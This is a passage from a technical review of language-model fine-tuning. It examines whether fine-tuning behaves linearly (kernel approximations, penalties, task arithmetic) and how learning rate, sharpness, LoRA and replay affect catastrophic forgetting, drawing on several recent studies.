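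Their experiments, however, are evidence against laziness as a general account of deep learning. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when they forced it to be lazy. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. A simpler linear method with random features had reached 84.2%. The lazy networks also failed to fit the training images, with accuracies of 61.0% and 55.0% on them.

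Those networks started from random weights, so the lazy versions could use only random features. Fine-tuning has a better chance of being lazy without this disadvantage, because pretraining has already built useful features. The starting error $\|f_{\theta_0}-y\|$ in the condition above is also smaller, but only if the model can nearly do the task already.

### The first tests on pretrained language models

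Malladi and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition. They consider ever wider versions of a model, all pretrained in the same way, and call a task *natural* if, before fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero on every example as the width grows. In other words, an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task. If the task is natural, the outputs don't grow with width, and fine-tuning can still change them, then in the limit of infinite width the outputs change linearly with the weights and the gradients stay fixed.

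A task can satisfy the first condition only with a suitable prompt. To classify a film review, for example, the researchers append "It was" and a blank, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" filling it. The older method adds a new classification layer on top of the model. If that layer starts from random weights, its initial answers are poor however good the model is, so the task can't be natural.

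Prompts also mattered in practice. Without a prompt, kernel regression trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. The gap without a prompt was this large even though the researchers had first fitted the new layer with the rest of the model frozen.

Their tests used RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanks, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. They repeated each test on five random samples of the data. The table shows average test accuracy for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

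| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, on more varied text (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |

Kernel regression performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. That alone doesn't show that fine-tuning is linear, because two different methods can reach the same accuracy. So Malladi and colleagues also put the weight change from fine-tuning into the first-order expansion to see how much of the improvement remained, and compared the kernels before and after training. Eight tasks consistently passed all the checks.

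The threshold for linearity was lenient, since the linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

Fine-tuning on TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. The TREC prompt was just a blank and a colon in front of the question, which gives little indication of what belongs in the blank. For MNLI and SNLI, placing "Maybe" between the two sentences produced ungrammatical text. Many MPQA examples are only one or two words long, so "It was great" follows them awkwardly.

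The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results. The kernel could not solve MNLI and SNLI well, even though the model was already much better than chance on both before fine-tuning. Yet the kernel could solve QNLI and RTE, where the model started near chance. If a good starting point were all that mattered, the kernel should have done well on MNLI and SNLI and struggled with QNLI and RTE. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand why these tasks behave this way.

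On AG News, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. The paper's explanation is that the run chosen for its accuracy used a larger learning rate than the kernel regime allows. The same model, prompt and data might therefore give nearly linear training at a small learning rate and nonlinear training at a larger one.

Adam also needs a different kernel. Early in training with a small learning rate, it behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. The matching kernel is

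$$K_{\text{sign}}(x,x') = \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x')\bigr).$$

This holds only early in training. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel can describe Adam training in general when batches are large.

Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning with SGD shows kernel behaviour, LoRA of high enough rank does too, with almost the same kernel. One of LoRA's two thin matrices starts with random entries, so its gradients are random projections of the full gradients, and random projections roughly preserve the inner products that make up the kernel. If full fine-tuning is not linear, the theorem gives no reason to expect LoRA to be.

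These results cover small classification datasets and one model that is tiny by current standards. They support the claim that fine-tuning is nearly linear for easy tasks in a familiar format, but people often draw a broader conclusion from them.

### Forcing linearity with a penalty

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues keep the model near its linearised version by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$ to a sum of squared errors. Let $R_0 = \|f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\|$ be the size of the original model's errors on the fine-tuning data. They assume that, within some radius $r$ of $\theta_0$, moving the weights a given distance changes the vector of outputs by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ times that distance. At training time $t$, the displacement then satisfies

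$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,R_0\;\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

The proof tracks two opposing effects on the displacement. The data can increase it at a rate of at most $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,R_0$, as long as the training error never rises above its starting value. The penalty shrinks it at a rate of $\lambda$ times its current length. The method applies the penalty only when moving back towards $\theta_0$ would not increase the training loss. The formula above covers the simpler case in which the penalty is always applied.

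In a long run, the bound levels off at $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,R_0/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the fraction becomes $t$, and the bound becomes $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,R_0\,t$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the length of the run. With $\lambda=5$ and $t=1$, the fraction is 0.199 instead of 1. With $\lambda=5$ and the training time of 0.003 from the earlier example, it is 0.00298 instead of 0.003, so the bound is small almost entirely because training stops early.

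To bound the gap between the fine-tuned model $f_t$ and its linearised counterpart $\bar f_t$, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also need $\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla f)$, which limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. They obtain

$$\|f_t-\bar f_t\| \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2R_0\left(\frac{4}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla f)\,R_0+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

A stronger penalty shrinks the term with $4/\lambda$ but leaves the 1 unchanged. The 1 appears because the linearised model in the proof trains without the penalty, so a very strong penalty keeps the network near its pretrained weights while the linear model moves away from them. The bound also keeps growing with training time, even though the displacement does not.

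As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the right-hand side tends to

$$4\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2\,\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla f)\,R_0^2\,t^2.$$

This is the same bound that Chizat and colleagues give for a model with $\alpha=1$, after adjusting for a factor of two in the loss. A short enough run is therefore provably close to linear without any penalty, provided that the weights stay within the radius $r$. With no penalty, the displacement bound guarantees this until

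$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda_0}, \qquad \lambda_0 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,R_0}{r}.$$

A penalty of strength $\lambda_0/2$ extends the guarantee by 39%, and one of strength $\lambda_0$ or more makes it permanent.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their linearity analysis covers only fine-tuning runs with the explicit penalty. They believe ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes impose a similar constraint implicitly, but they leave any bounds for that case to future work.

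Calculating how short "short enough" is for a real model requires the constants. The researchers estimate a Lipschitz constant for RoBERTa-base and find that it barely changes near $\theta_0$, rising from 0.0207 to at most 0.0211 within a distance of 0.174. But they fix the weights and compare the outputs for different inputs, which measures sensitivity to the input, while the theorems use sensitivity to the weights. These estimates therefore can't be used to calculate the bounds for a language model.

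### What the penalty did in practice

In their experiments, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues departed from the theory by using cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA at learning rates of $4\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$ on SST-2 and CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The gap in the table is the L2 distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart.

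| Penalty $\lambda$ | CoLA: displacement | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: displacement | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.520 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.589 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

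The penalty limits the displacement and lowers accuracy only slightly up to $\lambda=10$. At $\lambda=50$, accuracy is lower than without a penalty by 5.1 points on CoLA and 2.3 points on SST-2. The researchers suggest that moderate penalties have little effect on accuracy because good linear solutions exist close to the original weights.

The evidence for linearity is weaker. On SST-2, the strongest penalty cuts the displacement by a factor of 8.6 compared with no penalty, but the gap to the linear model falls by only 39%. If the gap came only from the second-order term of the expansion, it would have fallen about 74-fold. The gap also doesn't rise steadily as the penalty weakens. Removing the weakest penalty lowers it from 3.40 to 2.79, although the displacement grows by more than half.

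Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, since the two models train separately and can end up at different weights. But a developer who uses the linear model to predict the result of fine-tuning needs the whole gap to be small.

The KL figures in these experiments compare the fine-tuned model with the linearised one, and don't measure how far either has moved from the original. On SST-2, the KL is 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 at $\lambda=50$. In the three-token example of the first section, the forward KL was 0.369 when an answer with 10% probability nearly disappeared, so the agreement here is not especially close.

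Even an imperfect linear model could help choose between fine-tuning set-ups before training. The researchers compute the kernel from just 32 examples and take its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. When they trained the same weights on four tasks, accuracy was higher on the tasks with lower condition numbers.

Within a single task, the measure was much less informative. On the IMDb film reviews dataset, two choices of trainable weights had condition numbers of 5,899 and 9.6, but accuracies of 89.50% and 89.49%. The researchers point out that they used the same added constant for every choice, which makes comparisons between different kinds and numbers of trained weights unfair.

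### The kernel in larger models

A direct test of linearity is to recompute the kernel during training and see whether it has changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, did this for Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each more than 60 times the size of RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA to classify the sentiment of financial text, and found that the kernel changed in size but hardly in direction. When they treated each kernel matrix as one long vector, the cosine similarity between the kernel during training and the initial kernel was more than 0.99.

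A kernel that only grows or shrinks has a simple effect. If it doubles in size, the outputs move twice as fast, as if the learning rate had doubled. The linear theory still holds, but the training time needs adjusting, and so does the ridge strength that matches a given stopping point. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this in which the size of the kernel sets a new clock and the change in its direction becomes an error term. If the cosine similarity never falls below $1-\varepsilon$, that error is at most

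$$\frac{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

times the learning rate, the norm of the starting kernel and the norm of the loss gradient. For a cosine of 0.99, the factor is 14%. That is a good deal larger than the 1% the cosine might suggest.

The cosine is also insensitive to changes in the smaller eigenvalues. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and training raises the second to 10 while leaving the eigenvectors unchanged. The cosine between the old and new kernels is 0.996, even though the model now learns ten times faster in the second direction. A high cosine shows that the dominant directions have stayed the same, but the flatter ones can still change more, and most of the late movement in a long run occurs there, according to the previous section.

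Wang and colleagues used the starting kernel to choose extra training data. They began with 1,000 examples from a specialised field, such as medicine or law, and added the 9,000 general examples whose gradients best matched theirs. Average scores rose by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 from the specialised data alone. The starting kernel therefore contains useful information about training, but this is weaker evidence for linearity. Training on one example could improve results on others with similar gradients even if the kernel later changed.

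### When explicit linearisation makes a difference

Work on *task arithmetic* suggests that replacing a network with its first-order expansion before fine-tuning changes the result. If ordinary fine-tuning were already linear, this replacement should change almost nothing. Task arithmetic treats the displacement from fine-tuning as a vector that can be added to a model to give it an ability or subtracted to remove one. In a linear model, adding two displacements changes the output by exactly the sum of their separate effects, while a nonlinear network also has cross terms, like the $\delta_a\delta_b x$ in the two-weight model.

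Ortiz-Jimenez (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned linearised versions of models that combine images and text, and found that this substantially improved task arithmetic because the linearised models kept the effects of different displacements more separate. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) distinguishes training a linear model from simply switching to one after ordinary fine-tuning. Inserting the displacement from ordinary fine-tuning into the linear expansion leaves a gap in accuracy on the individual tasks, and training the linear model directly narrows that gap. The ordinary displacement was evidently not the best one for the linear model, so the two kinds of training had reached different weights.

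Linearisation has since become a standard tool for combining and editing models, and *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) also lists uses in continual learning and privacy. However, *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) observes that linearised models are less expressive during training and take more compute to run, and tries to give ordinary fine-tuning some of their advantages. There would be few advantages to transfer if networks were already linear throughout fine-tuning.

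These results mostly concern vision-language models, so they don't contradict the stable kernels that Wang and colleagues found. They fit the experiments of Malladi and colleagues, where the linear approximation often explains much of the improvement but can still miss a substantial part. Its accuracy depends on the task, the prompt and the learning rate, so a developer has to measure it for each run.

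### Linear changes can still be large

Even perfect linearity would not keep the model's outputs close to the original ones. In the limit that Chizat and colleagues study, the weights' displacement shrinks like $1/\alpha$, but the outputs still reach their targets. If the gradients of the training examples are linearly independent, a lazy model can fit any labels, including ones that reverse every answer the original model gave.

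The expansion does give a limit on how far each output can move:

$$|f_{\theta_0+\delta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{K(x,x)}\;\|\delta\|_2.$$

But $\sqrt{K(x,x)}$ is the length of the gradient on that prompt, and it can differ greatly between prompts and between models. Knowing that a run was short, or that its displacement was small, gives information only about the other factor.

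## The case that small learning rates preserve what a model can do

The least-squares theory gives little reason to prefer small steps to larger ones at the same training time. In experiments on language models, however, low learning rates have repeatedly preserved more of what a model could already do. In some of these experiments, this was true even when the low-rate run reached the same loss or had a longer training time.

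### Two learning rates on a medical task

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of about 10,100 patient notes with questions that require a clinical calculation. The training answers included worked reasoning. They trained each model for 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that did best on the medical task, as a developer probably would. They averaged that checkpoint's scores on following instructions, school mathematics and programming, but left out programming for Gemma3-4B because that model was weak at it before fine-tuning.

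| Model | Medical, $10^{-6}$ | Medical, $5\times10^{-6}$ | General, $10^{-6}$ | General, $5\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| Average | 53.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 38.1% |

On average, the lower rate cost 2.4 points on the medical task and saved 31 points of general ability.

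However, at any given epoch the low-rate run had only a fifth of the training time, so it may have forgotten less simply because its weights had moved less. Two other methods in the same experiments help test this. The first, a ridge penalty, raised the general score at the higher rate only from 38.1% to 39.5%, although a stronger penalty might have raised it more.

The second method trains at the higher rate and then averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, which shrinks the change in weights without altering its direction. It scored 40.1% on the medical task and 64.4% on general ability. Plain training at the lower rate beat it on both scores for all three models. Averaging in different proportions probably wouldn't match the low-rate run on both, since it should improve one score at the expense of the other. The higher rate apparently moved the weights in a worse direction,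 whether or not it also moved them further.

Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They treat training as a series of small changes of size $\lambda$ in the model's probabilities. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, they bound the damage to earlier abilities by

$$k_1\,\Delta + k_2\,\Delta^2\lambda.$$

Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so even under this theory they offer only limited protection. The theory also gives only an upper bound, and for a simplified version of fine-tuning, so it can't prove that large steps actually do more damage.

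A second result is that the largest safe step shrinks as training examples contain more "hard" tokens, those to which the model gives low probability. It falls as $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of hard tokens per example, so the safe step with 25 hard tokens is a fifth of the safe step with one. This fits an experiment in which the models judged how well products matched shopping queries. When the training answers contained only a label, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ did about as well as $10^{-6}$, but when they also contained reasoning, the lower rate was clearly better. Giving hard tokens less weight in the loss also helped. On the medical task at the higher rate, it raised general ability to 50.2%, still 19 points below plain training at the lower rate.

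### Equal loss, unequal forgetting

Rofin and colleagues controlled for progress on the training task by comparing runs at the same training loss. They trained four models with a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. After a short warm-up, each run kept a constant learning rate until the loss on held-out dialogues stopped improving or the run reached 30,000 steps. They measured general ability with six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Every run lost some general ability, and at any given training loss, the runs with higher learning rates had lost more.

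The internal representations had also drifted further at higher rates. With a layer's $k$ main directions in $Q_{\text{base}}$ for the original model and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ for the fine-tuned one, the mean principal angle is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\sigma_i\bigl(Q_{\text{base}}Q_{\text{FT}}^\top\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. For two planes that share a line and are tilted 60 degrees from each other, the angles are 0 and 60 degrees, and the mean is 30. The measure compares only the planes, so it would miss a rearrangement of the vectors within the same plane. Rofin and colleagues checked it on Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal vectors into many separate features. The change in those features correlated almost perfectly with the angle, so the blind spot seems not to matter much here.

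They also argue that the extra forgetting at higher rates can't come simply from larger weight changes, because runs at the same training loss have moved equally far "with respect to the SFT objective". This is true by definition if the phrase refers only to progress on the loss, but it doesn't follow if the phrase refers to weight distance. In the same two-weight model $f(x) = abx$, starting at $(1,1)$ with a target output of $2x$, both $(1.41,\,1.41)$ and $(4,\,0.5)$ fit the target perfectly, but the first is 0.59 from the start and the second is 3.04.

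Equal loss does not establish Rofin and colleagues' conclusion, because they never measure weight distance and their high-rate runs may well have moved further. The conclusion could still be right, since *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found no noticeable difference in weight drift between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't.

### What a large step costs

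To find out how the extra drift arises, Rofin and colleagues examined individual updates from the first 100 steps of fine-tuning. They evaluated the model at points along the straight line between the weights before and after each update. The principal angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along that line, while the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A large step therefore reduced the loss less per unit of drift than a small one.

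A parabola shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a step of size $\alpha$ lowers the loss by $g\alpha - \tfrac12 c\,\alpha^2$, where $g$ is the slope and $c$ the curvature. The step that lowers it most is $\alpha^* = g/c$. If each step adds drift of $m\alpha$, the drift per unit of loss reduction is

$$\frac{m}{g}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha/(2\alpha^*)}.$$

| Step size, as a multiple of $\alpha^*$ | Drift for the same loss reduction, relative to tiny steps |
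|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 |

Reducing the step from $\alpha^*$ to a tenth of it nearly halves the drift. Another tenfold reduction saves less than 5%.

The argument has two gaps. It adds up the drift from separate steps, although successive steps can partly cancel, and it assumes that fast and slow runs encounter similar slopes and curvatures. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about equal movement. Step length in weight space is also proportional to the learning rate, so by the same reasoning a high-rate run travels a longer path to reach the same loss. That path may double back and end no further from the start, but nobody can tell without measuring the distance.

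### A toy network that forgets

In least squares with full-batch gradient descent, the extra path would not affect the final solution, because every stable learning rate leads to the same minimiser, the one closest to the start. Rofin and colleagues therefore used a diagonal network, a slightly more complicated model in which each coefficient is a product $u_iv_i$ of two weights. The network had 100 coefficients and was trained on fewer than 100 examples, so many different solutions fitted the new task perfectly. Some features mattered only to the original task, some only to the new one, and some to both.

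Rofin and colleagues trained with small random batches until the loss was close to zero. High learning rates largely erased the features needed only for the original task. Low rates left the network closer to its pretrained state while still fitting the new data. The researchers cite earlier theory by Even and colleagues (2023) that large steps have the effect of shrinking the starting weights.

A single product, $w = uv$, shows how this can happen. Suppose successive batches push $w$ down and up equally, with gradients of $+1$ and $-1$. Each pair of pushes would cancel in a linear model, but here a step with gradient $g$ changes $u$ by $-\eta g v$ and $v$ by $-\eta g u$, which multiplies $u+v$ by $1-\eta g$ and $u-v$ by $1+\eta g$. A pair of opposite steps therefore multiplies both by $1-\eta^2$, and $w$ by $(1-\eta^2)^2$.

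| Learning rate | Steps | Training time | Share of $w$ that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 99% |

The feature fades even though the data give no overall reason to change it, and at equal training time it fades much more with large steps. Real gradients don't alternate this regularly, but one multiplication between weights is enough to make step size matter in a way the linear theory leaves out, and language models contain many of them.

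### How low is low enough

If the parabola is roughly right, lowering the rate should eventually stop helping. Marek and colleagues observed this in models with 6 million parameters. They pretrained each model until its loss on English text was 3.2 nats, then fine-tuned it until it reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates preserved more English, but each reduction helped less, and further reductions stopped helping once training was slow enough to follow gradient flow.

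A learning rate can also be too low for the task. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 395,000 mathematics examples, $5\times10^{-6}$ gave the best balance, although the same rate had done much damage on the medical task. Lowering the rate to $5\times10^{-7}$ limited the model's performance in mathematics.

### Sharp starting points and overtraining

Whether a learning rate is low depends on the model's curvature. In the parabola, $\alpha^* = g/c$, so doubling the curvature has the same effect on drift as doubling the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues tested this by fixing the fine-tuning rate and starting from successively later pretraining checkpoints, which have higher sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian). Starting from later checkpoints had the same effects as raising the learning rate, with steps overshooting more and representations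 drifting faster.

Computing sharpness exactly takes too much computation for a large language model. The researchers instead added a little random noise to every weight and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. On a model with 14 million parameters, where they could also compute sharpness exactly, this measure closely tracked the exact value.

This led Rofin and colleagues to attribute *catastrophic overtraining* to the learning-rate schedule. Springer and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, where longer pretraining can make a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. Pretraining usually ends with the learning rate falling towards zero. A constant rate $\eta$ tends to hold sharpness near the stability limit of $2/\eta$, so a falling rate lets sharpness rise.

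SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B suit this test because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. SmolLM3's forgetting after 500 steps of fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

A more direct experiment did not support the explanation. Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay over the second half. Sharpness behaved much the same in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the different pretraining data distorted the result, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

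Marek and colleagues provide some independent support. Among their small models with the same English loss, those pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less. But they also offer a competing explanation for overtraining, that a model eventually runs out of capacity to store information. Language models can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter. One of their small models, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter could, as long as a penalty discouraged changes to its English predictions.

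Both explanations may be partly right. Limited capacity could explain why forgetting gradually increases over a long pretraining run, but it doesn't obviously explain why forgetting suddenly jumps when the learning rate drops. And if a model has no spare capacity, changing the fine-tuning learning rate won't fix that.

### Small steps are not the same as few steps

Joshi and colleagues revisited several published settings where supervised fine-tuning had caused severe forgetting. They trained models in each setting for two epochs at a higher and a lower learning rate, with smaller batches at the lower rate. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. The last column compares training times, calculated from the peak learning rate and the number of steps.

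| New task and model | Higher rate: new task | Higher rate: earlier abilities | Lower rate: new task | Lower rate: earlier abilities | Training time, lower ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | +26.1 | −10.7 | +25.1 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| General knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| Instruction following, Llama-3.1-8B | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
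| General knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 | 1.6 |
| Instruction following, Llama-3.2-1B | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 | 1.6 |

On tool use, the model trained at the lower rate scored 1.03 points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A developer who picked the setting with the best task score would have gained one correct answer and lost 9.27 points of earlier abilities.

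The last column shows that training time can be a poor safety limit. Smaller batches mean more steps per epoch. On tool use, the lower-rate run took about 506 steps at $10^{-5}$, and the other took about 126 at $5\times10^{-5}$. In three of the five pairs, the run that forgot much less had the longer training time, so a limit on training time would have favoured the run that forgot more.

Batch size changed along with the learning rate in these pairs, so they don't separate the effects of the two. A wider sweep on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the learning rate matters more. At learning rates too low to cause catastrophic forgetting, the model generally learned the new task at least as well with batches of 16 as with larger batches, and forgot no more. The main findings also held for a 14-billion-parameter model.

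Chemistry questions gave a similar result. The setting with the best combined score gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 points on earlier abilities. The setting with the best chemistry score gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 on earlier abilities. In another experiment, the model learned chemistry and then tool use. With a high learning rate in the second stage, it reached 64.3% on tool use but largely lost its chemistry ability. When only the second stage's learning rate and batch size were lowered, it kept both abilities.

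In that experiment, the forgetting began early in the tool-use stage. Joshi and colleagues conclude that overtraining was not the main problem and that fewer epochs would not have prevented the damage. They base this on curves from one experiment, averaged over three runs, but Rofin and colleagues saw something similar on Tülu 3, a dataset of instructions and responses. General ability fell rapidly at the start and then stayed roughly level while the training loss kept falling. Stopping such a run early reduces what the model learns and preserves very little of its general ability. On the Anthropic dialogues, representations kept drifting slowly after the initial rapid change, so early stopping may be more useful there.

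No single threshold separates safe learning rates from harmful ones across these studies. The low rate of $10^{-5}$ on tool use is twice the rate at which Lin and colleagues' models lost about half of their general ability. Those medical runs were far longer, though, at up to 12,600 steps, and the models were smaller. A small learning rate can make a run of a given length much less destructive, but the length still matters.

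### When small steps learn too little

The bar exam was the exception in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,501 practice questions for American lawyers, with explanations. The setting with the best combined score gained 23.3 points on the exam but lost an average of 9.9 on other tasks, including 19 in mathematics. Among the settings that kept the average loss within 3 points, the best gained only 7.3 on the exam. A method that trains the model on its own outputs gained 18.5 within the same limit, so the model could learn the material without forgetting so much, but ordinary fine-tuning with small learning rates did not achieve this in two epochs.

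On chemistry, a third epoch at low learning rates brought only modest gains and did not match the best results from higher rates. But a third epoch adds just 50% to the training time, while the rates in the sweep span a factor of 20, so the experiment does not show whether a much longer run would catch up.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that some tasks need a long run when the learning rate is small. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, Gemma3-4B reached its best medical score at around epoch 12, after some 7,600 steps. A run of two to five epochs, the usual length according to Sun and Raskutti, would have stopped well before that. A model trained at a very low rate for the usual number of epochs may therefore keep its earlier abilities mainly because it has learned little of the new task.

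Average scores can also hide important losses. In the settings with the best combined scores, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell from 21.5% to 18.0% after training on chemistry and to 10.7% after training on the bar exam. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 77.2% to 75.1% and 65.2%, respectively. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require the model to write an answer, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Rofin and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests, so their results may understate the damage from high learning rates.

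Finding a good learning rate doesn't require a full sweep. Joshi and colleagues searched for one by lowering the rate whenever earlier abilities fell by more than 2 points and raising it otherwise. The search needed four settings instead of the sweep's 21. It found the same best settings as the sweep for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam it found a setting whose combined score was 2.7 points below the sweep's best. The search does require testing earlier abilities during tuning, because none of the warning signs they looked for in the training run itself was useful.

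### LoRA and replay

In Lin and colleagues' medical experiments at $5\times10^{-6}$, models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original matrices fixed, kept more of their general ability but hardly learned the task. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B had general scores of 56.7% and 75.7%, far above those from full fine-tuning, but medical scores of only 17.3% and 23.7%. They probably learned so little because LoRA usually needs much higher rates. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, for instance, used $4\times10^{-4}$.

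Gemma3-4B's general score after LoRA was only 12.4%, and it was identical to four digits at both learning rates. That match suggests that such a low score could come from a problem with the answer format or the evaluation as much as from severe forgetting.

In a cleaner comparison, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and stopped when the loss on held-out text began to rise. With LoRA, the model both learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning. It still forgot with full fine-tuning, so a low learning rate and early stopping were not enough to prevent forgetting.

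Replay, which means including text like the original training data during fine-tuning, was much more effective. In the Spanish experiments, Marek and colleagues added a penalty on forward KL over English text, which reduced forgetting, and lower learning rates still helped when combined with the penalty. In a separate test, they mixed English text into the Spanish batches and trained on both with the ordinary next-token loss. The model could then train at a high learning rate and reach its Spanish target much faster, without the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes.

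The replay text need not come from the original dataset. When Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, they had the model generate its own replay text from an empty prompt. A KL penalty on that text almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge. The same penalty worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data, but next-token training on that data caused more forgetting than no replay. A plausible reason is that next-token training makes the model learn the unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only discourages it from changing its predictions.

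Lin and colleagues had also tried a KL penalty on the medical task and found almost no benefit. Their coefficient was only 0.001, compared with 10 in several of Marek and colleagues' experiments. The two studies also differ in models, tasks and the form of the penalty, so the failure is only weak evidence against penalties on output change in general.

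## The case that output change, not weight change, predicts forgetting

Forgetting is a change in outputs, so output distance on the old tasks has to track it. But nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning, so Shenfeld and colleagues measure output distance on prompts from the *new* task instead. They claim that this distance predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks better than any measure of weight change they tried.

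### Two ways of learning the same task

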